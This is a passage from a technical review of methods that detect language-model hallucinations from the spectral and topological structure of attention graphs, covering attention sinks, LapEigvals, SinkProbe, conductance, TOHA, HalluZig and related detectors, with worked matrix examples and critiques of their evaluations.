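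Sinks with large value vectors may matter in language models too. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) found that their hallucination detector, SinkProbe, relies mostly on these sinks. They acknowledge that this is a correlation, and they did not intervene on the sinks.

### Effects on centrality and clustering

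Eigenvector centrality gives a node a high score if high-scoring nodes point to it. It gives the first token in a causal attention graph the entire score and every other token zero, because the first token is an absorbing state. This happens with any softmax weights, even if no head has a sink, so the measure is useless here without correction. PageRank adds random jumps between nodes, which helps only partly. With its usual settings and even attention, three tokens still score 0.81, 0.12 and 0.07.

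Sinks can also create clusters. A node's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked to each other. Suppose an undirected graph has five tokens, and each token after the first has an edge to the first token and to the one just before it. The average clustering coefficient is 0.77, and no two tokens are more than two steps apart. Removing the first token leaves a chain of four with a clustering coefficient of zero, whose ends are three steps apart. High clustering and short paths are the signs of a "small-world" network, so a sink alone could make a text's attention graph look like one.

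*Spectral Geometry of Attention* (Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov, 2026) shows that sinks also distort spectral measures. The largest squared singular value of the attention matrix is n if all n tokens attend only to the first, but 1 if each token attends only to itself. The larger value reflects how much attention one token receives, not how much information the head moves.

They correct for this by weighting each token according to the average attention it receives. In one example, a head had a strong sink but still passed information between other tokens. Its scores on standard measures were similar to those of a head that only attended to the sink, while the corrected measure distinguished the two. Across the heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the corrected measure also depended less on the sink score.

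### Whether to drop sinks from the graph

Deleting the sink and rescaling the remaining weights can make an idle head look active. Suppose a token gives 0.95 of its attention to the sink, 0.04 to one word and 0.01 to another. After rescaling, the two words have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the head appears to attend strongly to the first word. Leaving the weights at 0.04 and 0.01 avoids this, and the analyst can report the sink's share separately as a rough sign of how inactive the head is.

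Removing only the first token can also leave other sinks in place. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens that become sinks at the depth where the first token's sink is weakest and remain sinks for 2 to 22 layers.

To describe what a head writes, it is usually better to keep every token and weight each edge by what it contributes, as Kobayashi and colleagues or Cunningham and Muça Cirone do. Small-value sinks then nearly disappear from the graph, while broadcasting sinks remain. But these weights would underestimate the effect of cutting an edge to a small-value sink, because they don't include what other tokens would contribute if the sink didn't take up the attention.

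## Detecting hallucinations from the eigenvalues of attention graphs

Attention sinks have little content, but how much attention they receive differs between a language model's correct and incorrect answers. Binkowski and colleagues built their detector SinkProbe on this difference. It grew out of an earlier detector, LapEigvals, which treats each attention matrix as a graph and uses the eigenvalues of its Laplacian. These eigenvalues help predict errors, but they are simple combinations of attention weights. They don't measure bottlenecks in the flow of information, although LapEigvals was built on the expectation that they would.

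### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each answer a score, where a higher score means the answer is more likely to be false. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random false answer scores higher than a random true one. Suppose two false answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two true answers score 0.6 and 0.1. The false answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

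High recall can make a useless detector look good. Noël (2026), in *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, looked for mistakes in language models' calls to software tools. One measure based on the attention graph caught 213 of the 217 faulty calls by Llama-3.1-8B (98.2% recall), and Noël describes such measures as near-perfect detectors. But only 23.6% of the calls it flagged were faulty, so it must have flagged about 900 of the 1,000 calls. Flagging every call would have caught all the faults with a precision of 21.7%. The measure's AUROC was 0.54. Combining five measures worked much better, with an AUROC of 0.90 for Mistral 7B.

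### The LapEigvals method

Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, had three open models answer questions from six datasets. GPT-4o mini compared each answer with the correct one, and the researchers counted every wrong answer as a hallucination. Their method has four steps:

1. For each head, compute a graph Laplacian from the attention matrix.
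2. Keep the k largest eigenvalues, with k between 5 and 100.
3. Join the eigenvalues from all heads and layers into one list, and compress it to 512 numbers.
4. Train a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict from these numbers whether the answer is wrong.

The Laplacian is

$$L=D-A,\qquad d_{ii}=\frac{1}{T-i+1}\sum_{u=i}^{T}a_{ui}$$

Here A is the attention matrix, a_ui is the weight that token u gives to token i, and T is the number of tokens. D is a diagonal matrix whose entry d_ii is the average attention that token i receives from the tokens that can attend to it. The ordinary Laplacian uses the total, but the researchers chose the average to make the values independent of the text's length.

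LapEigvals had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.89, and it beat the other attention-based methods in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. These figures come from a single training run. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the AUROC of LapEigvals with Llama-3.1-8B stayed between 0.88 and 0.90 when the researchers reworded the prompt in four ways. Performance fell when they trained the classifier on one dataset and tested it on another. All the methods transferred poorly to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

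The researchers also tested each head separately on TriviaQA. In 91% of Llama-3.1-8B's heads, the eigenvalues differed significantly between right and wrong answers. With thousands of answers, even a small difference is statistically significant, so the signal is widespread but not necessarily strong in any one head.

### Why the eigenvalues are sink scores

Under a causal mask, every entry of A above the diagonal is zero. D has entries only on the diagonal, so L is also zero above the diagonal, which makes it a triangular matrix. The eigenvalues of L are the numbers λ for which the determinant of L − λI is zero. The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so

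$$(l_{11}-\lambda)(l_{22}-\lambda)\cdots(l_{TT}-\lambda)=0$$

The solutions are the diagonal entries of L themselves:

$$\lambda_i=d_{ii}-a_{ii}=s_i-a_{ii}$$

The average d_ii is the sink score s_i of token i, and a_ii is the token's attention to itself. The 2025 team already knew that L is triangular and used this to avoid a compute-intensive calculation. In 2026, Binkowski and colleagues recognised that its diagonal entries are sink scores minus self-attention.

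Take two attention matrices for the same four tokens:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0.5&0.5&0&0\\0.6&0.2&0.2&0\\0.1&0.5&0.2&0.2\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0.5&0.5&0&0\\0.2&0.6&0.2&0\\0.5&0.1&0.2&0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

In A, token 3 attends mostly to token 1, and token 4 mostly to token 2. In B, it is the other way round. Yet both matrices have the same column totals and the same diagonal, so this table describes either of them:

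| Token | Attention received | Tokens that can attend to it | Sink score | Self-attention | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 4 | 0.55 | 1.0 | −0.45 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.5 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0 |

A bottleneck depends on how the edges connect groups of tokens, but each of these eigenvalues depends only on the weights in one token's column. The success of LapEigvals is therefore not evidence that hallucinations involve bottlenecks. Other quantities from linear algebra do distinguish the two matrices, such as the largest singular value, which is 1.34 for A and 1.32 for B.

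The first token's self-attention is always 1, so under this formula its eigenvalue is its sink score minus 1, which can't be positive. The last token's eigenvalue is always zero. A list of the largest eigenvalues can therefore leave out the first token, even though it is usually the strongest sink.

### SinkProbe compared with LapEigvals

SinkProbe drops the self-attention term. For each head, it takes the k highest sink scores and gives them to a logistic regression. Binkowski and colleagues compared it with six other methods on four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They used seven datasets, including two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and UMWP.

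Another method used the eigenvalues of the attention matrix. That matrix is also triangular, so its eigenvalues are each token's attention weight on itself. The comparison therefore shows how much each component of LapEigvals contributes. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four models.

| Dataset | Self-attention only | LapEigvals | SinkProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
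| HaluEvalQA | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| NQ-Open | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| SQuADv2 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| TriviaQA | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| UMWP | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

SinkProbe beat LapEigvals in 26 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, by about 0.02 on average, and was the best of all seven methods in 23. This small but consistent advantage suggests that subtracting self-attention slightly weakens the signal from sinks. On the two smallest datasets, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, SinkProbe's score varied across the five test splits with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.06, so single comparisons there are weak evidence. The reported scores also use each method's best value of k, which probably makes them all slightly optimistic.

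The classifier needed only a few sink scores. When the researchers penalised it for using many inputs, it kept between 1% and 4% of them, for example 38 of 6,720 with Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K. The strongest sink in a head was almost always in the prompt, but those ranked third or lower were often in the model's answer, especially in maths problems. Most of the top sinks were special tokens, spaces, punctuation or markers of the answer's format. The classifier may therefore be detecting something about how the model laid out its answer, since a wrong solution might have more steps and line breaks.

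Viganò and colleagues instead try to remove the effect of sinks. They use their corrected spectral measure to estimate a model's uncertainty from selected heads, without training a classifier. In one test, a model had to copy either a string of zeros or the same string with a single 1 in it. As the strings got longer, the model's output probabilities became nearly the same for both, while the spectral measure still differed. The uncertainty estimates improved most on long inputs, such as texts to be summarised. Parts of the attention matrix other than sinks can therefore also help to predict errors.

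### A matrix and its transpose

Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) make a more general criticism of spectral detectors in *Self-Attention as Transport*. They prove that a large class of spectral measures can't distinguish a matrix from its transpose, in which every edge points the other way, and they call this orientation blindness.

They first divide each column of the attention matrix by the square root of its total, which gives a matrix M. Any square matrix can be split into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part:

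$$M=\underbrace{\tfrac12(M+M^{T})}_{\text{symmetric}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12(M-M^{T})}_{\text{antisymmetric}}$$

Transposing M leaves its symmetric part unchanged and reverses the sign of its antisymmetric part. Any measure computed from the symmetric part alone therefore gives the same result for M and its transpose.

Singular values don't distinguish M from its transpose either. The squares of M's singular values are the eigenvalues of MᵀM, and the squares of Mᵀ's singular values are the eigenvalues of MMᵀ. If MᵀMv = λv for nonzero λ, multiplying both sides by M gives MMᵀ(Mv) = λ(Mv), so λ is an eigenvalue of both products. In the simplest example, token 2 attends to token 1 in one matrix and token 1 attends to token 2 in the other. Both matrices have singular values 1 and 0.

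This matters little in a model with a causal mask, because token order already shows which way each edge points. The theorem is more important for models without a causal mask, such as BERT, where two tokens can attend to each other with different weights.

Dahlem and colleagues class LapEigvals as a blind method and say it uses a symmetrised graph. They did not run it because they considered the theoretical argument sufficient. But the 2025 method does not symmetrise the graph. For the transpose of matrix A above, its formula gives eigenvalues of 0.13, 0.05, 0 and 0, which differ from those for A. As matrices A and B show, LapEigvals does lose information about which tokens attend to which, but not about the direction of the edges.

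To complement the symmetric measures, they propose an asymmetry coefficient G, the size of the antisymmetric part divided by the size of M. G is the same for a matrix and its transpose, so it measures how one-sided the attention is without showing which way it points. Under a causal mask, it reduces to

$$G=\sqrt{\frac{1-s}{2}}$$

where s is the diagonal's share of the sum of M's squared entries. In a causal model, G is therefore a measure of self-attention. Adding it to a classifier that used symmetric measures raised the AUROC by an average of 0.012 over 15 combinations of model and dataset, after a correction for answer length. The gain was statistically clear in five of them, and in one there was a clear loss.

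### Conductance

The main measure in *Self-Attention as Transport* is conductance, which does measure bottlenecks. Each token appears twice in the graph, once as a token that attends and once as a token that receives attention. The edges between the two sets have the attention weights. Conductance comes from the division of the nodes into two groups that cuts the smallest share of the edges:

$$\phi=\min_S\frac{w(S,\bar S)}{\min\big(\text{vol}(S),\,\text{vol}(\bar S)\big)}$$

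S is one group and S̄ is the other. The numerator is the total weight of the edges between the groups, and the volume of a group is the sum of its nodes' edge weights. If two tokens attend only to themselves, the graph has two unconnected pieces and the conductance is 0. If each token attends equally to both, the best division cuts half the weight and the conductance is 0.5.

Finding the best division of a large graph is impractical, so the researchers estimate it from M's second singular vector. A classical result, the Cheeger inequality, ties conductance to the second singular value σ₂:

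$$\frac{\phi^2}{2}\le 1-\sigma_2\le 2\phi$$

They interpret low conductance as attention concentrated on too few tokens, and high conductance as attention spread too thinly. This interpretation fails for sinks. If every token attends only to the first, all the edges meet at one node, so any division cuts every edge of the smaller group and the conductance is 1, the highest possible value. Low conductance is better understood as a sign that the tokens form groups that draw on separate sources, as when each token attends only to its nearest predecessors in a long text.

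Conductance also depends heavily on the model. Dahlem and colleagues prove that if causal attention is perfectly even, dividing a text of any length at any point gives a conductance of at least 1/5. On the HaluEval dataset, about 18% of GPT-2's heads fell below 1/5, compared with 51% in the small open model Pythia-160M and 80% in the decoder of Google's Flan-T5.

Much of the information in conductance is also available from simpler measures. The researchers compared real attention matrices with random ones in which each token received the same total attention as in the real ones. Conductance relative to these random matrices was barely better than chance at detecting hallucinations, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.57. Most of its signal came from how much attention each token received, which is also the basis of sink scores. The second singular value still had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.80 in the same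 comparison, so how the edges connect tokens also seems to matter.

### The effect of answer length

If a dataset's false answers are longer than its true ones, any measure that changes with length will appear to detect hallucinations. Dahlem and colleagues found that answer length alone detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, 0.74 on the medical dataset MedHallu and 0.56 on TruthfulQA.

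Sink scores are vulnerable to this problem because they tend to fall as texts get longer. If every token spreads its attention evenly, the first token's score is 0.09 in a text of 50 tokens and 0.03 in a text of 200. Neither LapEigvals nor SinkProbe controls for length. Dahlem and colleagues also cite *The Illusion of Progress*, a 2025 paper by several of the LapEigvals researchers, which found that simple rules based on answer length can match complex detectors.

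It is unknown how much this problem affects LapEigvals and SinkProbe, because they were tested on answers that the models wrote themselves. Dahlem and colleagues instead gave the models the true and false answers supplied with each dataset and recorded the attention as the models processed them. The AUROC of 0.96 for length on HaluEval therefore applies only to the supplied answers. The models' own true and false answers to the same questions may differ less in length.

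To control for length, the researchers sorted the answers into groups of similar length. Within each group, they subtracted any remaining linear effect of length from the scores, then compared false answers with true ones. This lowered AUROCs by up to 0.28. On HaluEval, almost all the short answers are true and almost all the long ones are false, so the corrected AUROCs depend mainly on medium-length answers.

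The researchers summarise the remaining signal as AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.84, but that range describes the better results. Their main table has 45 scores for conductance and σ₂ across small models and three datasets, and 30 of them are below 0.62. On TruthfulQA, none is above 0.61. The scores are also slightly inflated because the researchers used the correct labels to decide whether a high or low value indicated hallucination, so a useless measure would score a little above 0.5 by chance. On HaluEval, the signal also appeared in newer models of up to 8 billion parameters, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.79.

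### A signal that changes direction

Whether low or high conductance signals hallucination varies between datasets, so the direction has to be chosen for each one. On HaluEval, 47.5% of the hallucinations were in the third of answers with the lowest conductance, but on MedHallu, 45.1% were in the third with the highest. A detector trained on one dataset could therefore do worse than guessing on the other. Dahlem and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 labelled examples would be enough to set the direction for a new use.

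They attribute the reversal to the model's attention being too restricted on HaluEval and too diffuse on MedHallu. Their theory links both low and high conductance to errors, so it would have fit a signal in either direction. Answer length could explain the reversal more simply. Hallucinated answers tend to be longer than true ones on HaluEval (a correlation of 0.70) but shorter on MedHallu (−0.21). If conductance tends to fall as answers get longer, this difference alone would reverse the signal.

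The length correction should remove most of this effect, but the direction was consistent across groups of similar length in only 7 of 12 model-dataset combinations. The researchers attribute this to noise in short texts. Whatever the cause, the evidence for two kinds of attention failure is weak, especially on MedHallu, where the signal was much smaller.

### Valid and invalid proofs

*Geometry of Reason*, by Noël, uses spectral measures of attention graphs to judge whether mathematical proofs are valid. A language model reads the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The method averages each attention matrix with its transpose before computing the Laplacian. This makes the Laplacian symmetric instead of triangular, so its eigenvalues are no longer its diagonal entries and generally depend on the whole graph.

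Matrices A and B still have the same eigenvalues after this step: 0, 0.43, 0.71 and 0.95. Their symmetrised graphs are identical except that tokens 1 and 2 have swapped places, and eigenvalues don't depend on how the nodes are labelled. Most other ways of rewiring the graph would change the eigenvalues.

Noël computes four main measures for each layer. The Fiedler value is the Laplacian's second-smallest eigenvalue, which is higher when the graph is better connected. The other three also use the model's internal vectors for the tokens. Smoothness is high when tokens with strong edges between them have similar vectors, which makes this sum small:

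$$\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}\,\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2$$

W_ij is the symmetrised attention between tokens i and j, and x_i is the vector of token i. The high-frequency energy ratio (HFER) measures how much of the variation in the vectors occurs between strongly connected tokens. Spectral entropy measures how evenly the variation is spread over the Laplacian's eigenvectors. Any success of these three measures may therefore come as much from the token vectors as from the attention graph.

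The study used 454 proofs and seven models. For each model, the best measure separated valid from invalid proofs by 2.1 to 3.3 standard deviations. A single cut-off classified 86% to 96% of the proofs correctly when Noël chose the measure, layer and cut-off on the same data. When he chose them on separate data, accuracy was 83% to 86%. Always answering "invalid" would have been right about 57% of the time.

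These figures use labels that the detector helped to determine. Lean had originally accepted 154 of the proofs and rejected 300. Noël examined rejected proofs that the detector classified as valid, and relabelled 33 to 51 of them as valid for each model, on the grounds that Lean had rejected them for technical reasons such as a missing import. Two people then reviewed 51 relabelled proofs. They judged about 65% to be logically sound, while in another 14% the model had written that the proof was unfinished. Changing labels only where they disagree with the detector will raise its measured accuracy even if some of the changes are wrong. A fairer review would also have covered the rejected proofs that the detector classified as invalid.

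A larger problem is that people wrote all 154 accepted proofs, while language models wrote all 300 rejected ones. The detector could be recognising who wrote a proof. Noël ran two controls for this:

- **Proofs by models only.** He compared 16 relabelled proofs with 16 that contained real errors, all written by models. The Fiedler value differed by 1.3 standard deviations, but the other measures did not differ significantly. The detector had also helped to select the 16 "valid" proofs, so some difference was to be expected.
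- **Damaged human proofs.** He deleted steps from human proofs or replaced lemmas with incorrect ones, which produced 40 invalid proofs in a human style. In Llama-3.2-1B's last layer, HFER rose from 0.331 to 0.378, a difference of 1.1 standard deviations.

The damaged proofs are better evidence that the measures respond to errors. But the effect is only about a third as large as the same model's best result in the main comparison, so authorship may account for much of that result. Deleting a step also makes a proof read less naturally, whether or not the logic depends on that step. A comparison with valid proofs that had been edited just as heavily would separate the effect of errors from the effect of unnatural text.

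Noël also checked the effect of length by sorting the proofs into five groups from shortest to longest, and accuracy was 91% to 98% in every group. However, he doesn't report what share of each group was valid or how accurately length alone would classify the proofs. If nearly all the shortest proofs were valid, for example, calling every short proof valid would also be accurate. The difference between valid and invalid proofs shrank from 6.7 standard deviations for single-step proofs to 1.3 for those with seven or more steps, so the measures worked least well on the most complex proofs.

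In a more practical test, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 attempts at each proof, and each measure was used to pick one. Choosing by HFER gave a correct proof 34.2% of the time, compared with 29.8% for the model's own probabilities and 22.4% for a random choice. Combining HFER with the probabilities gave 37.1%. Because the same model wrote all the candidates, authorship can't explain HFER's advantage over random choice, though length could have contributed.

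The signal was much weaker for mathematics written in ordinary language. On 227 worked solutions to problems from the MATH dataset, the difference fell to 0.78 standard deviations. The best cut-off was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 76.6% for always giving the more common answer. On a smaller set with equal numbers of valid and invalid solutions, accuracy was 68.4%.

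## Detecting hallucinations from the topology of attention graphs

Another group of hallucination detectors uses the topology of attention graphs, meaning which tokens are connected and which connections form loops. In most published comparisons, these detectors do slightly better than LapEigvals. However, simpler quantities, such as a token's strongest attention weight or its attention to itself, seem to provide much of the same signal.

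### Persistence instead of a threshold

Whether two tokens are connected depends on the cut-off the analyst uses to decide which edges to keep. In the graph of "The dog barked loudly", a cut-off of 0.55 leaves "loudly" on its own, while a cut-off of 0.45 connects it to "The". Topological methods avoid choosing a single cut-off by lowering it gradually and recording how the graph changes.

We ignore the direction of the edges and start with four separate tokens. When the cut-off drops to 0.6, "dog" joins "The" and "barked" joins "dog". At 0.5, "loudly" joins "The", so all four tokens are in one group. Weaker edges merge nothing further, but they can close loops, which some methods also track. Mathematicians call this approach persistent homology because it shows how long each group or loop persists as the cut-off moves.

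The edges that merge groups form the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects every node with the smallest total length. If an edge's length is 1 minus its weight, the tree here has edges of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, for a total of 1.3. A small change in the weights changes this total only slightly, but it can delete an edge from a graph built with a fixed cut-off.

### TOHA

Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, use such a tree to measure how firmly an answer is attached to its prompt. Their detector, TOHA (topology-based hallucination detector), is meant for tasks where the prompt contains a text that the answer should follow. For each head, it works as follows:

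1. Set the distance between two tokens to 1 minus the attention weight between them.
2. Set all distances within the prompt to zero, which in effect merges the prompt into one node.
3. Find the minimum spanning tree that joins the answer's tokens to that node.
4. Divide the tree's length by the number of tokens in the answer.

Suppose an answer has two tokens. The first gives a weight of 0.7 to a prompt token. The second gives 0.1 to a prompt token and 0.6 to the first answer token. The distances are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4, and the tree uses the two shortest, so its length is 0.7 and the score is 0.35. If the first token's weight on the prompt falls from 0.7 to 0.2, the length rises to 1.2 and the score to 0.6. A higher score means a hallucination is more likely.

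TOHA averages the scores of at most ten heads, which it chooses using about 100 labelled answers. Four of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads and three of Llama-2-7B's separated hallucinated answers from correct ones well on all three datasets the researchers compared. Even a single head gave good results.

The experiments covered five models, but only three of them on MS MARCO and CNN/DM. The strongest competing method overall was SelfCheckGPT, which checks an answer against the model's other answers to the same prompt. The table shows the range of AUROCs across models.

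| Dataset | Task | TOHA | SelfCheckGPT with 20 extra answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Questions about a passage | 0.77–0.96 | 0.75–0.83 |
| CoQA | Questions in a conversation | 0.79–0.92 | 0.75–0.95 |
| MS MARCO | Questions with long answers | 0.65–0.76 | 0.60–0.67 |
| XSum | One-sentence summaries | 0.65–0.69 | 0.61–0.75 |
| CNN/DM and recent news | Summaries | 0.56–0.60 | 0.59–0.60 |

TOHA did better in 13 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset and worse in seven, without the cost of generating extra answers.

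The labeling method may partly explain the high scores on SQuAD and CoQA. On these two datasets, Bazarova and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly. They counted it as hallucinated if it shared few words with the reference and GPT-4o confirmed the error. SQuAD's reference answers are phrases from the passage, so the correct answers there are copied from it word for word. Exact matches also tend to be short, and the researchers did not test how well answer length alone would predict hallucination. On the other three datasets, which had no such filter, the AUROC never exceeded 0.76. Bazarova and colleagues attribute the weaker results on long answers to the small share of tokens in those answers that are hallucinated.

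### What the tree measures

Under a causal mask, the score has a simpler interpretation. Let each answer token keep only its strongest edge to an earlier token. Following these edges back always leads to the prompt, so together they form a spanning tree, and the minimum spanning tree can't be longer. For an answer with the set of tokens R, this gives

$$\text{score}\le\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\Big(1-\max_{j<i}A_{ij}\Big)$$

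In both versions of the worked example, the two sides are equal. The minimum tree is shorter only when a later token links an earlier one to the prompt better than the earlier token's own attention does. That requires the later token to have two fairly large weights, which is difficult because its weights sum to 1. TOHA's score is therefore probably close to 1 minus the average of each token's largest weight.

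This makes TOHA sensitive to how concentrated attention is. A token that spreads 0.9 of its attention evenly over nine prompt tokens is at a distance of 0.9 from the prompt, while one that gives 0.4 to a single prompt token is at a distance of 0.6. The score can also be low when most of the strong weights point to other answer tokens. If the first answer token gives 0.9 to a prompt token and every later one gives 0.9 to the token before it, the score is 0.1.

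Concentration could still be a useful signal in the right heads. Many of the heads TOHA chose are copying heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and attend to what followed it. Averaging the scores of the four strongest copying heads, without using any labelled answers, gave AUROCs 0.01 to 0.12 below those of the full method on CoQA and MS MARCO. TOHA may therefore largely detect whether the model is copying from the prompt. If so, it would tend to miss errors made of copied phrases and flag correct paraphrases.

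Attention sinks complicate this account. When a copying head has nothing to copy, it often attends to the first token, and Bazarova and colleagues saw this more in hallucinated answers. But the first token is part of the prompt, so strong attention to it lowers the score. A head with all its attention on the first token would score zero, the same as a head that copied perfectly.

### Comparison with the share of attention on the prompt

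Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, had used a more direct measure of attention to the prompt. For each head, they compute the lookback ratio

$$\text{LR}=\frac{\bar A_{\text{context}}}{\bar A_{\text{context}}+\bar A_{\text{new}}}$$

where the two terms are the average weight per token on the given text and on the answer so far. A linear classifier then combines the ratios of all heads.

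The ratio uses averages per token, so it isn't quite the share of attention on the prompt. If 100 prompt tokens together receive 0.6 of the attention and 10 answer tokens together receive 0.4, the ratio is 0.13. With 40 answer tokens and the same totals, it is 0.38.

The classifier had AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.91 on passages the researchers had already marked for judging, and 0.82 to 0.85 when they moved it between question answering and summarising. On fixed chunks of eight tokens, which are closer to real use, its AUROC after such a move was only 0.66. A classifier that used the model's internal vectors scored lower in that setting, at 0.56 to 0.59.

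Bazarova and colleagues compared the two measures using TOHA's procedure for choosing heads:

| Model and dataset | Lookback ratio | TOHA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CoQA | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Llama-2-7B, XSum | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CoQA | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, XSum | 0.58 | 0.69 |

TOHA clearly adds something to the lookback ratio, but the improvement may not come from topology. TOHA uses a token's strongest weight instead of an average, which would matter in a copying head even without a tree. Bazarova and colleagues did not include the average strongest weight as a control, which would have been a fairer comparison. They also tested the lookback ratio outside its original design, which learns from every head.

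### Loops that persist across layers

TOHA analyses each head separately. *HalluZig* instead averages the heads in each layer, keeps the strongest 10% of edges, and follows loops from layer to layer. This brings back a fixed cut-off, although the results changed little when the researchers kept between 5% and 30% of edges.

HalluZig uses zigzag persistence, which allows edges to be removed as well as added, whereas ordinary persistence only adds them. Between two layers, it adds the next layer's edges and then removes those that only the earlier layer had. A loop's lifetime is the number of layers it survives. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, then uses a summary of these lifetimes to predict whether the answer is hallucinated.

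The researchers expected hallucinations to produce many short-lived loops. But in their main experiments they treated loops that lasted fewer than five layers as noise and discarded them, so the detector can't pick up the shortest ones.

The number of loops within a layer also carries little information. In any graph, the number of independent loops equals the number of edges minus the number of nodes plus the number of separate groups, so ten tokens in one group with 14 edges have five loops. HalluZig keeps the same percentage of edges in every layer, so the length of the text determines the number of edges and nodes. The lifetimes carry more information because they depend on which edges survive into the next layer. Following loops across layers raised F1 by about 13% over analysing each layer on its own, but the researchers did not compare HalluZig with text length alone.

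On a set of passages with human labels, HalluZig's best runs had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.83, against 0.68 to 0.72 for the strongest baseline, an attention score from a detector named LLM-Check. The average over five runs was about 0.79. The difference between best and average runs matters more in the comparison with LapEigvals on question answering:

| Dataset and model | LapEigvals | HalluZig, best run | HalluZig, average of five |
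|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| NQ-Open, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

On average, HalluZig was worse on NQ-Open and better on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA answers were split 711 to 91 between the two kinds, so each test set had fewer than 20 of the rarer kind.

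### Errors in generated code

Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTD*, apply the same spanning-tree measure to computer code. They count a program as a hallucination if it fails its tests, which gives clearer labels than asking a language model to judge. For every head, they measure how firmly the code is attached to the prompt and the prompt to the code, the loops in each direction, and the average self-attention of the prompt and of the code. They train a classifier on all these features together.

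CodeTD's AUROCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.86 on three Python benchmarks and five models of about 7 billion parameters each. It beat LapEigvals, the strongest baseline overall, in 14 of 15 comparisons, by about 0.03 on average. It also beat TOHA in all 12 comparisons.

The self-attention averages alone account for most of the advantage over LapEigvals. Voronkova and colleagues trained the classifier on only these averages for two of the benchmarks, and they report results for four of the five models. The averages beat LapEigvals in seven of the eight comparisons. Adding the trees and loops raised the AUROC by only about 0.01 on average. The gain was larger, about 0.035, for two smaller models, and the topological features often helped when the researchers trained on one benchmark and tested on another.

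### Curvature and context sharing

In *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026) use Forman-Ricci curvature to look for bottlenecks. An edge's curvature depends on the weights around its two ends, and they interpret low curvature as a sign that information has few alternative routes. In all four models they studied, most heads in the last layer had lower curvature when the model hallucinated.

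Curvature is slow to compute, so their detector uses two substitutes. One is the entropy of a head's attention. The other, "outgoingness", adds the out-degrees of the two tokens that an edge connects. The weights a token gives out always sum to 1, so if the edge to itself doesn't count, its out-degree is 1 minus its self-attention. The outgoingness of an edge between tokens u and v is then

$$(1-A_{uu})+(1-A_{vv})=2-A_{uu}-A_{vv}$$

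By this definition, the curvature-inspired feature is another measure of self-attention. This would explain why adding average self-attention as a separate feature changed the AUROC by about 0.01 at most.

Jalilifard and colleagues report an average gain of about 0.034 over their two baselines, LapEigvals and EigenScore. EigenScore measures how much several answers to the same question vary. Compared with the stronger baseline in each case, their main set of features scored about 0.013 higher on average but did worse in three of 16 cases.

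When Llama 3.1 and Mistral hallucinated, their attention was more spread out, while in Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, tokens attended more to themselves. Jalilifard and colleagues describe both as impaired context sharing, an explanation that is hard to refute because it fits opposite patterns. They acknowledge that their measures can't distinguish such failures from attention sinks or gaps in the model's knowledge. They also criticise TOHA because an answer can be strongly linked to an irrelevant part of the prompt.

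Even when two models behave alike, different heads may carry the signal of hallucination. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared lookback ratios in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and heads. For the same hallucinated token, the ratios of heads at matching positions had a correlation of 0.04. This is unsurprising because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. LEMON therefore trains a graph neural network on attention graphs without using head order. Across 16 language models, it outperformed the baselines on models it had not seen in training, beating the strongest baseline by up to 0.14.

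### Whether changing attention changes the errors

TOHA, HalluZig, CodeTD, the curvature study and Lookback Lens all compare attention with errors. None of them changes the attention weights to see whether the errors change.

Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B generate eight possible continuations at a time and kept the one their detector rated best. This raised the share of correct summaries on XSum from 49.0% to 58.6%. The result shows that the detector is useful for choosing between texts, but the experiment did not change how the model computed attention.

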